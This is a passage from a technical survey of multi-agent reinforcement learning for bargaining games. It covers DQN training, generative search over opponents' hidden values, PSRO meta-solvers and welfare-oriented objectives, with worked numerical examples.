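$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the game ends before the player's next turn} \\ \max_{a'} Q^-(s', a') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is the final payoff, $s'$ is the information state at the player's next turn, and $Q^-$ is a slightly older copy of the network, which keeps the target $y$ from changing with every network update. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between $Q(s, a)$ and $y$. The target should not apply the discount again, because $r$ already includes it.

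Suppose all estimates start at 0, and player 1 opens by asking for everything except the book. Player 2 makes a counteroffer. At turn 3 player 1 asks for both hats and a ball, and player 2 accepts. If γ = 0.9 and the deal counts as made at $t = 3$, player 1's payoff is 7 × 0.729 = 5.10. With a plain table and a step size of 0.1, the estimate for the turn 3 request rises from 0 to 0.51. The next time player 1 updates the estimate for its opening move, the target is the best estimate at turn 3, so the opening's estimate rises to about 0.05. The payoff from a deal at turn 9 would have to pass back in this way through the estimates for turns 7, 5 and 3 before it affected the opening.

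The agent also has to try moves that look bad, or it would never find out that some of them are good. In Konicki and colleagues' setup, the agent starts with entirely random moves and gradually reduces their share to 2%. They store up to 200,000 past decisions and start training once they have 10,000, drawing 64 at a time at random. Their network has one hidden layer of 100 units and trains for 150,000 steps, settings they chose by random search.

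A network with one output per offer works when there are a few dozen offers, but it scales badly. Higa and colleagues trained agents on seven negotiation problems with between 10 and about 10,000 possible agreements. Their nine fixed opponents included four past champions of an annual competition for negotiating programs. A DQN with one output per offer reached a deal in 84.0% of negotiations, compared with 93.0% for the hand-written strategies and 99.9% for Higa and colleagues' network. Their network chooses a value for each issue separately, which for the pool above would take 9 outputs instead of 24. It also learns by a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of moves directly, without estimating each move's payoff.

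The learning method seems to explain most of the gap in deal rates, since a policy-gradient agent with one output per offer reached 99.3%. The separate outputs matter more for payoffs than for the deal rate. On the largest problem with strongly opposed interests, the DQN earned 0.359 on a scale from 0 to 1, the policy-gradient agent with one output per offer earned 0.562, and the network with separate outputs earned 0.738.

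Policy-gradient methods can also fail when rewards come only at the end. In the large multi-party games in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026), such a method did worse than simple planning and worse than not negotiating at all.

### Self-play, and a threat that shouldn't work

A DQN needs an opponent to train against. The easiest opponent to obtain is another DQN that is learning at the same time, with each treating the other as part of its environment. In this setup, called independent self-play, the environment changes as the other network learns. Suppose player 2 accepts anything worth 6 points, and player 1 learns to ask for both hats and a ball. Meanwhile, player 2 may learn that refusing brings a better offer two turns later. Player 1's estimates and the old games in its memory are then based on a strategy that player 2 no longer uses.

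Two networks can also get stuck in the equilibrium where both demand the whole pool and reject every offer, since neither can improve its outcome by exploring alone.

In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers trained DQNs and several policy-gradient agents by self-play and kept the best, a DQN. In the undiscounted game, they played it against four agents that search ahead. The DQN averaged 7.05 points against the most cooperative of these agents, which averaged 5.63. Against a copy of itself, the DQN averaged only 4.85, its lowest score against any of the five opponents. The two copies together earned 9.70 points a game, less than the 10 they would have earned if the entire pool had gone to one player at random. Two copies of the cooperative agent together earned 13.34.

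Chang's study was an early attempt to apply deep reinforcement learning to bargaining without conversation. Two players divide three issues, each of which they can split in any proportion. One values the issues at (1, 2, 3) and the other at (3, 2, 1). They have 20 rounds to reach a deal, and the learner scores −1 if they fail. The values are the same in every game, so the learner can learn the opponent's values in training and never has to infer them during play.

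The agent has two networks, one that accepts or refuses offers and one that makes them. The second outputs the centre and spread of a distribution for each issue, and the agent draws its offer at random from these distributions. Each network has a part that estimates the expected payoff, so training can favour moves that did better than expected. Against an opponent that conceded steadily, with no discounting, the best version averaged about 5.05 of a possible 6 points. With discounting, the agent reached deals at times on average within 8% of the optimum found with calculus.

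Chang trained the two networks against each other, one proposing and the other responding, with a discount factor of 0.95. At first the responding network accepted almost anything. Around the 1,600th round of training, it unexpectedly started refusing offers until the deadline, and both networks' scores fell to −1. After that the proposing network offered more. Chang interprets the refusals as a non-credible threat, which subgame perfect equilibrium rules out.

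This would be interesting if it holds up, but the evidence is weak. Each refusal scores −1 for the responder too, so the learning rule should push it back towards accepting, and Chang doesn't identify what would sustain the threat. A sudden collapse could also happen because both networks are changing and stop being adapted to each other. Chang compares the result to an evolutionary study of one-round bargaining, in which fair offers spread once players could see who had refused low offers before. Chang's proposer has no such record, only whatever effect past refusals have had on its weights.

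The results against fixed opponents are easier to interpret. Against a tit-for-tat program that estimated the other side's values, the agent learned to settle in about four moves near the Nash bargaining solution, which gives each side 4 points. A cruder tit-for-tat program made its concessions on the issue it valued most, and the agent learned to exploit it, moving towards a split worth 5 points to itself and 3 to the program.

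### Generative Best Response: searching over hidden values

A DQN makes each decision with a single pass through its network. A program can instead use the time before each move to try out possible continuations. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, does this with a tree search guided by neural networks. Both players see the whole board in those games, but a bargaining program must assume some values for player 2 before it can simulate player 2's reply to an offer.

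Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models*, the published version of the work that produced the self-play results above, solve this by training a network to guess the hidden values. They call the method Generative Best Response, or GenBR. It uses three networks:

- a policy network $p(s, a)$, which suggests how promising each move is;
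- a value network $v(s)$, which estimates the final payoff from an information state;
- a generative network $g(h \mid s)$, which samples a full state of the game $h$, including the opponent's values, from what the player can see.

Training looks like AlphaZero's, except that only one player learns. The opponent is a fixed mixture σ of policies. Each game goes as follows.

1. The program draws one opponent policy from the mixture, and chance draws the pool and the values.
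2. On the opponent's turns, the drawn policy moves. On the learner's turns, the program runs a search and plays the move it recommends.
3. After each search, the program stores how often the search tried each move, as a lesson for the policy network. It also stores the true state, hidden values included, as a lesson for the generative network. It can do this because it is running the game and knows what chance drew.
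4. When the game ends, it stores the final payoff with every information state along the way, as a lesson for the value network.
5. It updates all three networks. The search uses older copies, which the program replaces every 200 games.

#### The search

Each search consists of 300 simulated continuations from the current information state. A simulation starts by sampling the opponent's values from the generative network, and then samples which policy in the mixture the opponent is using. From there it plays forward. The sampled policy makes the opponent's moves, and at the learner's own turns the search picks the move with the highest score:

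$$\frac{W(s,a)}{N(s,a)} + c \cdot p(s,a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

$N(s)$ counts the visits to this information state, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried move $a$ there, and $W(s,a)$ is the total payoff from those tries. The first term is the move's average payoff so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the policy network gives high probability and the search has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches an information state that isn't in the tree yet, it adds that state and uses the value network's estimate instead of playing on. If the game ends first, it uses the actual payoff. Either way, it adds the result to the total payoff of every move the learner made along the path.

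Li and colleagues set $c$ to 20 when the agent maximises its own payoff. Suppose the search has made 100 visits. It has tried the request for both hats 96 times, with an average of 5.8 and a policy weight of 0.5. It has tried the request for both hats and two balls 4 times, with an average of 3.5 and a policy weight of 0.2. The scores are 5.8 + 1.03 = 6.83 and 3.5 + 8 = 11.5, so the next simulation tries the second request. If the second request's average stays at 3.5, its score drops below the first's after its twelfth visit, and the search returns to the first. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits.

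The search tree has one node per information state, regardless of the hidden values a simulation assumes. Simulations in which player 2 wants the book therefore update the same averages as those in which player 2 wants the balls. If these simulations had separate nodes, the search could choose a different move for each set of hidden values, which the real player cannot do.

#### A belief update, worked

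Suppose player 1 has valuation (1, 3, 1), and player 2 always asks for exactly the item types it values at 2 or more per unit. If player 2 asks for the book and the balls, then it must value a book and a ball at 2 or more each, and a hat at less than 2. Of the 14 initially possible valuations, only (4, 0, 2) and (2, 1, 2) fit this request. The two were equally likely before the request, so each now has probability 1/2.

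This changes what player 1 should do. Suppose player 2 also accepts any offer worth at least 6 points to it. Player 1 can accept the current offer of both hats, worth 6 points, or ask for a ball as well, for a total of 7. At the start, player 2 would have rejected that request under 6 of the 14 valuations. Now the request leaves player 2 with 8 points under one remaining valuation and 6 under the other, so player 2 is certain to accept. At γ = 0.9, getting 7 points one turn later is worth 6.3 now, so player 1 should ask for the ball. At γ = 0.85, it is worth 5.95, so player 1 should accept the current offer.

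The generative network has to learn such updates from examples. For this game it has a separate output for each of the three item types, giving probabilities for values from 0 to 10. After player 2's request, a well-trained network would give equal probability to 4 and 2 for the book, equal probability to 0 and 1 for a hat, and probability 1 to 2 for a ball. But the program samples the three values separately, so half the time it draws (4, 1, 2) or (2, 0, 2), which make the pool worth 12 and 8 instead of 10. It then replaces each impossible draw with the nearest permitted valuation, changing (4, 1, 2) to (4, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 2) to (2, 1, 2). After this correction, the two permitted valuations each have the correct probability of one half.

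This is partly luck. If the candidates were (10, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0), a quarter of the draws would be (10, 5, 0). The permitted valuation nearest to that is (8, 1, 0), which the evidence has already excluded.

#### Which policy is the opponent using?

So far player 1 knew the opponent's policy. In training the opponent comes from a mixture, so the program has two unknowns, the state $h$ and the policy $\pi$. Li and colleagues split the problem:

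$$\Pr(h, \pi \mid s, \sigma) = \Pr(h \mid s, \sigma) \cdot \Pr(\pi \mid h, \sigma)$$

The generative network approximates the first factor. Bayes's rule gives the second exactly, because once the values are known, the program can compute how likely each policy was to produce the observed moves.

Suppose half of all opponents follow the rule above and half pick one of the 24 splits at random. A rule-following player 2 with either of the two matching valuations always requests the book and balls, while a random player 2 requests them with probability 1/24. With any of the other 12 valuations, only a random player 2 would make this request. After the request, each matching valuation has probability 25/62, or about 40%, and the other 12 share the remaining 19%. If a simulation samples (2, 1, 2), the opponent follows the rule with probability 24/25, by Bayes's rule. If it samples (5, 1, 1), the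 opponent must be random, because a rule-follower with those values would have asked only for the book.

This works because the opponent draws its policy afresh in every game. Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026) point out in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* that carrying a belief about the policy from one game to the next is riskier. The common Bayesian approach assumes that a single policy from a library explains all the games so far. If the opponent switches between two policies from game to game, the probabilities can settle on one of them. Nguyen and colleagues instead estimate how often the opponent uses each policy by finding the proportions that make the observed games most likely. They tested this in a simplified poker game and two sizes of Deal or No Deal. When the opponent was a mixture of library policies, the method came close to a true best response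 after observing as many games as the opponent had information states.

### Does the search help?

Li and colleagues tested GenBR in the undiscounted game against three fixed opponents: a random player, a DQN trained against the random player, and a DQN trained by self-play, which was the strongest. They compared seven learners against each opponent, averaging over 30 random seeds. Six used the search and differed only in where the hidden values came from, and the seventh was an ordinary DQN.

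| Learner | Where player 2's values come from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat | the true values | among the best |
| Exact | the exact probabilities, by Bayes's rule | among the best |
| Learned | the generative network | starts level with uniform, then catches up with the best |
| Uniform | any permitted valuation, all equally likely | in between |
| Bad 1 and bad 2 | always the first, or always the last, permitted entry in a database | worst of the searches |
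| DQN | no search and no sampling | matches uniform only against the two weaker opponents |

Against the two weaker opponents, the searching agents needed only a few games to reach a level that took the DQN many more. Against the self-play opponent, the DQN never caught up, and after 20,000 games it still did worse than even the search that assumed all valuations were equally likely. So good guesses about the hidden values help, but much of the advantage comes from searching at all.

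The comparison favours the search in some ways. It counts games but not simulations. A learner has at most five turns in a game, so GenBR may simulate up to 1,500 continuations for each game it plays, while the DQN simulates none. The 20,000 games give the DQN at most 100,000 decisions to learn from, fewer than the 150,000 training steps Konicki and colleagues settled on. GenBR also needs more access to the opponent, because it must be able to compute what each opponent policy would do with any values in any situation, whereas a DQN only has to play against it.

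The exact method did well because, with a fixed opponent and 14 possible valuations, this game is small enough for a program to check each valuation. Li and colleagues include it as a benchmark for the learned network, which they built for games with too many hidden possibilities to list.

GenBR keeps searching during real play, and it still assumes that the opponent comes from the mixture it trained against. If none of the policies in that mixture could have made the opponent's moves, GenBR can't use Bayes's rule to update its beliefs. Including a random policy prevents this, because a random player could make any move, but it doesn't ensure accurate predictions. Nguyen and colleagues found that when no mixture of library policies matched the opponent, methods that relied on the library did no better than assuming the opponent moved at random. A good reply therefore depends on having the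 right opponents in the mixture. Li and colleagues choose them with PSRO, which adds each newly trained best response to the pool.

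## Which opponents should an agent train against?

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keeps a growing list of policies, measures how they do against each other, and uses the results to decide which of them the next learner should train against. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* after observing that agents that learn independently can overfit to the opponents they train with.

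### The PSRO loop

The list starts with one policy for each player, often one that makes random legal moves. Each iteration then has four steps.

1. **Simulate.** The program plays every pair of policies against each other many times and records the average payoffs in a table. This table is the empirical game.
2. **Solve.** The meta-strategy solver reads the table and returns a mixture for each player, which is a probability for every policy on that player's list.
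3. **Respond.** For each player, the program trains a new policy against the other player's mixture, drawing one opponent from it at the start of each game. The training method can be a DQN or a search method such as GenBR.
4. **Extend.** The new policies join the lists, and the program returns to step 1 to simulate the pairs that are missing from the table.

The loop stops after a fixed number of iterations, or when training no longer finds a policy that earns more than the mixture. If the solver returns a Nash equilibrium of the table and the best responses are exact, stopping for the second reason means the mixtures are an equilibrium of the whole game. With a DQN, a better policy may exist that training failed to find.

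A mixture of complete policies produces the same games as a single opponent that randomises its moves in the right proportions, provided players remember everything they have seen and done (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026, *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*). An agent training against the mixture therefore still faces a fixed environment.

The loop requires many games. After 40 iterations each player has 41 policies, so the table has 1,681 entries. Wang and Wellman average 1,000 games per entry in their poker experiments, so filling a table of that size would take about 1.7 million games. Training the policies takes more games. Bighashdel and colleagues allow 10,000 games for each best response in poker, or 2 million for two players over 100 iterations. They reduce this by letting both players learn from the same games, and their best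 version came close to ordinary PSRO with half the training games.

In the bargaining game, the learner first trains against a random opponent. With a pool of 1 book, 2 hats and 3 balls, this opponent chooses uniformly among 24 splits and accepting, so it accepts any offer with probability 1/25. The learner therefore gains nothing by asking for less than the whole pool. It does better to ask for everything and wait for a lucky counteroffer, since one in eight random splits is worth at least 9 points to player 1. The first trained policy is likely to be very demanding as a result. A best response to that policy has to make generous offers, because the demanding policy accepts nothing else.

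### Tough and soft

Suppose that after some iterations each list contains two policies worth keeping. The tough policy demands most of the pool and hardly concedes. The soft policy proposes reasonable splits and accepts most offers. The payoffs below are invented averages over many pools and valuations, with player 1's payoff listed first.

| | Player 2 tough | Player 2 soft |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 tough** | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
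| **Player 1 soft** | 3, 9 | 7, 7 |

The simplest solver always returns the newest policy, which works badly here because the best response to soft is tough and vice versa. If both players start soft and always respond to the other's latest policy, they both turn tough, then soft again, and their total alternates between 14 and 0 forever.

Mixing tough and soft play avoids the cycle. Let $p$ be the probability that the opponent is tough. Playing tough then earns $9(1-p)$ on average, and playing soft earns $3p + 7(1-p) = 7 - 4p$. The two are equal at $p = 0.4$. If both players are tough 40% of the time, each earns 5.4 on average and neither can gain by changing, so this is a Nash equilibrium of the game in the table. In the other two equilibria, one player is always tough and the other always soft.

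### Double oracle and fictitious play

When the solver returns a Nash equilibrium of the current table, PSRO becomes a learned version of double oracle, which Wang and Wellman credit to McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003). Training against the equilibrium is a natural choice because the learner searches for a policy that would upset the current solution. In the example, the next learner would face a tough opponent in 40% of games.

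The equilibrium of a small table can be a poor guide to the whole game, because it depends on the few policies in the table and a best response to it is fitted to one mixture. Suppose the learner could find either of two new policies. The first earns 5 against tough and 6 against soft, and the second earns 3 and 7.5. Against the mixture that is tough 40% of the time, the second earns more, 5.7 to 5.6. If the opponent were tough 46.5% of the time, the first would earn more, 5.54 to 5.41. So a small change in the mixture changes which policy joins the table.

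Double oracle can also be very slow. Wang and Wellman construct a game with 1,000 strategies for each player in which the best outcome pays each player 100 and requires both to use strategy 1,000. Double oracle starts from strategy 1 and adds strategy 2, and the new equilibrium is for both players to use strategy 2. Against strategy 2, strategy 3 earns 0.2 and strategy 1,000 earns 0.199, so double oracle adds strategy 3. It continues through the whole list one strategy at a time. Against an even mixture of strategies 1 and 2, strategy 3 earns 0.1 and strategy 1,000 earns 0.102, so a learner training against that mixture would add strategy 1,000 next.

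That game is artificial, but *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) proves that double oracle can be very slow on a whole family of games. The number of states in these games grows in proportion to $k$, and each game has an equilibrium in which each player mixes just two policies. Yet double oracle can need at least $2^{k-1}$ iterations to get close to an equilibrium, which is more than a million at $k = 21$. This is a worst case, in which the algorithm always picks the least helpful equilibrium and the least helpful best response when several are available.

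Fictitious play, which dates from Brown (1951), instead trains against an equal mix of all the policies so far, so the solver doesn't need the payoff table. In the 1,000-strategy game, it would find strategy 1,000 on the second iteration. In the tough and soft example, it would train against an opponent that is tough with probability 50%.

The average of past policies changes slowly, which keeps the learner from switching repeatedly between equilibria, but it also still includes every bad policy. After 40 iterations, the learner still plays one game in 41 against the random starting policy, and as many against each outdated early policy. It can raise its average payoff by exploiting these opponents, although a capable opponent would never behave like them. Fictitious play converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and a few other classes of game, but bargaining games in general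 are not in these classes.

Lanctot and colleagues proposed a compromise that searches for an equilibrium but keeps every policy's probability above a small minimum. Other researchers have mixed the equilibrium with the average.

### Regularised replicator dynamics

Wang and Wellman's own solver also stops short of the equilibrium. It uses replicator dynamics, a process from evolutionary biology in which successful types become more common. Let $\sigma_i(s)$ be the probability that player $i$ uses policy $s$, and let $\sigma_{-i}$ be the other player's mixture. The rate of change is

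$$\frac{d\sigma_i(s)}{dt} = \sigma_i(s)\,\big[u_i(s,\sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i})\big].$$

The bracket compares the payoff of policy $s$ with the average payoff of player $i$'s current mixture. A policy that does better than average gains probability, and one that does worse loses it. The program takes small steps of size $\alpha$:

$$\sigma_i \leftarrow P\!\left(\sigma_i + \alpha\,\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt}\right).$$

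Here $P$ replaces the result with the nearest valid set of probabilities, meaning non-negative numbers that add up to 1.

Regularised replicator dynamics (RRD) starts with equal probabilities and repeats this update until the players' summed regret within the table falls to a threshold $\lambda$. The process doesn't always converge, so RRD also stops if it reaches a maximum number of updates, in which case it returns the mixture with the lowest regret so far.

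In the example, both players start at 50% tough. Against that mixture, tough earns 4.5, soft earns 5, and the mixture averages 4.75. Each player's regret is 0.25, so the summed regret is 0.5, above a threshold of 0.3. The probability of tough changes at a rate of 0.5 × (4.5 − 4.75) = −0.125. With a step size of 0.1, that probability falls to 48.75% and the summed regret to 0.43. With a step size of 0.001, which Wang and Wellman use in poker, RRD reaches the threshold after about 350 updates, when the opponent is tough 46.5% of the time.

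The threshold sets where the solver falls between fictitious play and double oracle. At 0.5 or above, RRD stops before its first update and returns the average. As the threshold approaches 0, the mixture approaches the 40% equilibrium.

RRD has a weaker theoretical guarantee than double oracle. Wang and Wellman prove that if the best responses are exact and RRD can always reach its threshold, PSRO with RRD ends with a table containing a pair of mixtures whose regret in the whole game is at most about $\lambda$ per player. Double oracle eventually reaches an exact equilibrium, but in a large game it may need far more iterations than anyone can run. Wang and Wellman argue that progress within a realistic budget matters more.

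### Testing the solvers on bargaining

Wang and Wellman compared five solvers on their version of the bargaining game, with γ = 0.9. They computed best responses with a DQN, set the RRD threshold to 0.3, and ran each solver five times.

Two of the five solvers use coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a pair of policies from a known distribution and tells each player which one to use. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither player gains by ignoring the mediator and committing to one policy before learning what it drew. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) introduced solvers of this kind to PSRO. One of the two picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. The other, maximum Gini, spreads the probability as evenly as the equilibrium conditions allow.

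In the tough and soft table, the version with the highest total payoff has both players choose soft with probability 3/7, and has one choose tough and the other soft with probability 2/7 for each of the two ways this can happen. Both players can't choose soft more often than that, because a player would then gain by always being tough. The table below shows what each solver would do in the example.

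| Solver | Chance that the learner meets a tough opponent | Total payoff if both players follow the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Double oracle (mixed equilibrium) | 40% | 10.80 |
| Fictitious play | 50% | 9.50 |
| RRD with threshold 0.3 | 46.5% | 9.98 |
| Maximum-welfare correlated equilibrium | 28.6% | 12.86 |
| Maximum-Gini correlated equilibrium | 46.5% | 10.28 |

The total payoffs describe the solver's target, but they don't predict which solver will produce the best policies. To test that, Wang and Wellman took the finished table from each solver and measured the social welfare of the best single pair of policies, a Nash equilibrium, the plain average, and each of the two correlated equilibria. RRD's tables had the highest welfare on all five measures. Training against RRD's mixture even gave a better maximum-welfare correlated equilibrium than training against maximum-welfare correlated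 equilibria did.

Five wins out of five is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the five measures all come from the same tables and so aren't independent. The results also varied between runs. The social welfare of the Nash equilibria had a standard deviation of 1.14 across RRD's five runs and 1.11 across double oracle's five. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so gaps of less than about 1.4 points could easily be chance.

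The experiment also measured welfare, not regret. At a Nash equilibrium of the final table, no player can gain by switching to another policy in that table, but Wang and Wellman don't report how much a player could gain by switching to a new policy. The bargaining results show that RRD found policies that reach better deals together, but not that these policies are harder to exploit.

Wang and Wellman do explain RRD's success in terms of regret, but their evidence comes from Leduc poker, a simplified two-player game small enough to calculate regret exactly. RRD reached low regret much faster than the other solvers in this game. Its mixtures had higher regret within the table than the exact equilibria, as the threshold requires, but lower regret in the whole game. Wang and Wellman infer that a mixture with lower regret in the whole game is a better training target. RRD beat double oracle at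 every threshold they tried and did best at 0.35, an intermediate value.

They also found that a target with lower regret is not always better. Training against the mixture of existing policies with the lowest regret in the whole game did worse than RRD's less extreme choice, and in some games worse than double oracle, because that mixture may barely change when a new policy is added to the table. The learner then keeps producing similar policies. In the 1,000-strategy game, the lowest-regret target stays at about strategy 1, and training adds strategy 500 and others like it.

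### Why equilibrium and efficiency can pull apart

In the tough and soft table, soft against soft has the highest total, but it isn't an equilibrium because either player could switch to tough and earn 9 instead of 7. The mixed equilibrium has a total of 10.8, which is 3.2 less, partly because 16% of the games are tough against tough and end without a deal.

Other games have larger gaps. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a version of the prisoner's dilemma whose only equilibrium has a total payoff of 2, while mutual cooperation has a total of 6. An engineer who asks for equilibrium play has chosen the worse outcome, perhaps without noticing. *Generalized Response Objectives for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang and Wellman, 2024) uses the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 1 to 5. If both name 5, each gets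 6 points, but a player who names 4 instead gets 7. Undercutting continues until both name 1 and get 2 each. Double oracle always ends there, although when both name 5, neither player can gain more than one point by deviating.

Sometimes an efficient equilibrium exists, but the search misses it. Suppose someone adds a third policy, firm, to the tough and soft table. Firm proposes the same split as soft but refuses anything worse. It earns 7 against soft and against itself, and both players earn 0 when firm meets tough. If both players are firm, neither gains by switching, because tough would earn 0 and soft would earn 7. Both playing firm is therefore an equilibrium, with the full total of 14. But a learner facing the 40% mixture would never pick firm, which earns only 4.2 there, compared with 5.4 for tough or soft. Double oracle could therefore stop at the mixed equilibrium without adding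 firm.

This is a problem of equilibrium selection, which hardly arises in the two-player zero-sum games where researchers have tested PSRO most. All equilibria of such a game give a player the same payoff, so it doesn't matter which one PSRO finds. In bargaining, however, the equilibria range from efficient deals to no deal at all.

With two players, linear programming can easily find the correlated equilibrium with the highest welfare in a finished table. With many players it is harder. *Learning Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2021) reports that steering learning towards high-welfare correlated equilibria is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Even with two players, the solver can only choose among policies that training has already produced.

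### Solvers based on the Nash bargaining solution

One response is to have the solver aim directly at good joint outcomes. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* does this by looking for the Nash bargaining solution, which is the probability distribution $x$ over pairs of policies that maximizes the product of the players' expected gains over their no-deal payoffs $d_i$.

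Maximising the product directly is awkward, because the product isn't a concave function. A concave function has no false peaks, so a program that always climbs will reach the top. The logarithm of the product is concave and has its maximum in the same place:

$$g(x) = \sum_i \log\big(u_i(x) - d_i\big).$$

The solver starts with equal probabilities for all pairs, takes a step in the direction in which $g$ rises fastest, and projects the result onto valid probabilities, as RRD does. If the no-deal payoffs in the tough and soft table are 0, each player averages 4.75 when all four pairs have a probability of 25%. The slope of $g$ for each pair is the pair's total payoff divided by 4.75, which is 0 for tough against tough, 2.53 for the unequal pairs and 2.95 for soft against soft. A step of size 0.1 followed by the projection changes the probabilities to 5% for tough against tough, about 30%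 for each unequal pair and about 34% for soft against soft. Further steps raise the probability of soft against soft to 100%, where the product is 49.

Li and colleagues prove that the best $g$ found after $t$ steps is within

$$\frac{u^{\max} N \sqrt{|\Pi|}}{\kappa\sqrt{t+1}}$$

of the maximum. Here $N$ is the number of players, $|\Pi|$ the number of policy combinations and $u^{\max}$ the largest payoff. Halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many steps. The proof assumes that every combination of policies gives every player at least $\kappa$ more than no deal, with $\kappa$ above 0.

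The tough and soft table violates this assumption because two tough players get exactly their no-deal payoffs. So does any empirical game from Deal or No Deal that contains two policies that never agree with each other. The solver can still work, as it does here, but the theorem no longer guarantees its speed.

Li and colleagues tested their solvers on Colored Trails, a negotiation game in which players trade coloured chips to cross a grid towards a flag. In their version, two players each make one offer to a third, who accepts one or neither. A player loses 25 points for each step left to the flag and gains 10 for each leftover chip. They measured how far each solver's average outcome was from the Pareto frontier. The plain Nash bargaining solver came closest, 3 points ahead of the next best, and solvers based on the Nash bargaining solution took five of the top six places.

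That is good evidence that these solvers find efficient trades, at least in a game with one round of offers and no discounting. It is weaker evidence about whether the policies are stable. Nash bargaining doesn't account for the incentive to deviate, so in the example the learner trains only against soft opponents, and its best response is tough. The loop then keeps adding policies that exploit the mixture.

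Li and colleagues also use a version that picks the correlated equilibrium with the highest Nash product. In the example, it picks the same distribution as the maximum-welfare solver. This distribution gives each player a payoff of 6.43, and neither player gains by switching.

### Changing what the learner maximises

The solver decides whom the learner faces. Wang and Wellman's 2024 paper changes the learner's objective instead. In ordinary PSRO, the learner maximises its own payoff. They tried adding the opponent's payoff with some weight:

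$$\alpha\,u_i + (1-\alpha)\,u_{-i}.$$

Another objective replaces the opponent's payoff with the Nash product, $u_i u_{-i}$, and a third penalizes the difference between the two payoffs. The equilibrium calculation still uses each player's own payoff, so these objectives affect only which policies enter the table.

They tested this in a bargaining game similar to Deal or No Deal, but with independently drawn values and private no-deal payoffs. The table shows average payoffs in the final equilibria, with Nash equilibrium as the solver each time.

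| What the learner maximises | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | 4.26 | 4.95 | 9.21 |
| Own payoff, minus a penalty for inequality | 5.56 | 5.83 | 11.39 |
| Own payoff plus the opponent's, weighted | 9.24 | 3.44 | 12.68 |
| Own payoff plus the Nash product, weighted | 7.82 | 6.11 | 13.93 |

The Nash product raised the total by about half and left both players better off. The weighted sum also raised the total, but player 2 did worse than under the ordinary objective. The weighted sum worked best with a weight of 0.8 on the learner's own payoff, and it did worse with equal weights, which maximise the plain total.

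The welfare gains in Wang and Wellman's experiments didn't depend on which equilibrium they reported. An equilibrium's welfare can't exceed that of the best pair of policies in its table, and the equilibria under both new objectives had higher welfare than the best pair in any table from a solver that used the ordinary objective. Wang and Wellman also checked regret, which they hadn't done in the earlier bargaining experiment. The DQNs they trained to exploit the equilibria gained only about 0.01. Learned best responses can understate regret, but this is still the stronger of their two bargaining results.

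As a solver, RRD produced higher welfare than Nash equilibrium with the ordinary objective, but lower welfare with the Nash product. Wang and Wellman suggest that maximising the Nash product already keeps the learner from fitting too closely to the equilibrium, which makes RRD's early stopping unnecessary. If so, the best solver for bargaining may depend on what the learner maximises.

Nguyen, Gu and Wellman (2025) propose Ex²PSRO in *Explicit Exploration for High-Welfare Equilibria in Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. At each iteration, the method builds an exploration policy that imitates behaviour that has led to high welfare. It then trains a response to the solver's current mixture of policies while keeping that response similar to the exploration policy. Ex²PSRO needs no extra simulation, and it tended to find equilibria with higher welfare than ordinary PSRO did in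 a sequential bargaining game and a social dilemma. It can also be combined with other versions of PSRO, including those with better solvers.

Outside PSRO, *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) puts the trade-off into the training objective. It maximises the sum of the players' payoffs while penalising any player's regret above a fixed limit. In the tough and soft table, suppose the players choose independently and are equally likely to be tough. With a regret limit of 0, they must be tough 40% of the time, and their expected payoffs total 10.8. With a limit of 1 point, they can reduce this to 16%, and the total rises to 13.1. With a limit of 2 points, both can always be soft, which gives the full 14.

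### Recent work on PSRO

Much of the latest work on PSRO tries to reduce the loop's computation or make it more accurate, mostly in settings other than bargaining. Bighashdel and colleagues tested their shared training games on poker and on simulated moving particles. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* trains several candidate policies at each iteration and adds those that most improve the table as a whole, which reaches a given quality in fewer iterations. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to rewrite the solver's code. It separates the training mixture from the evaluation mixture in its instructions and lets the models improve both. This fits Wang and Wellman's finding that the best target for training may differ from the desired final solution.

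Two papers from 2026 test PSRO on bargaining. Nguyen and Wellman replace the simulator with a model learned from recorded games. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* replaces the payoff table with a game tree, which records the order of moves and what each player knows.

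## Does it help to model threats and beliefs in the game tree?

PSRO's payoff table records the average payoffs for each pair of trained policies over whole games. It leaves out the order of the offers and what a player could have learned from an offer before answering it. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of research on games estimated from simulation, notes that most techniques assume such a table. The alternative is a game tree, which branches at every decision.

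### What a payoff table leaves out

Suppose player 2 has two trained policies, A and B, and player 1 reveals a strong outside offer in half of all games. In those games A earns 6 points and B earns 2. When player 1 reveals nothing, A earns 5 and B earns 8. The table lists only the averages, 5.5 for A and 5 for B, so player 2's best choice is to play A every time. A game tree has a separate decision for each case, so player 2 can use A after a revelation and B otherwise, for an average of 7 points without training a new policy.

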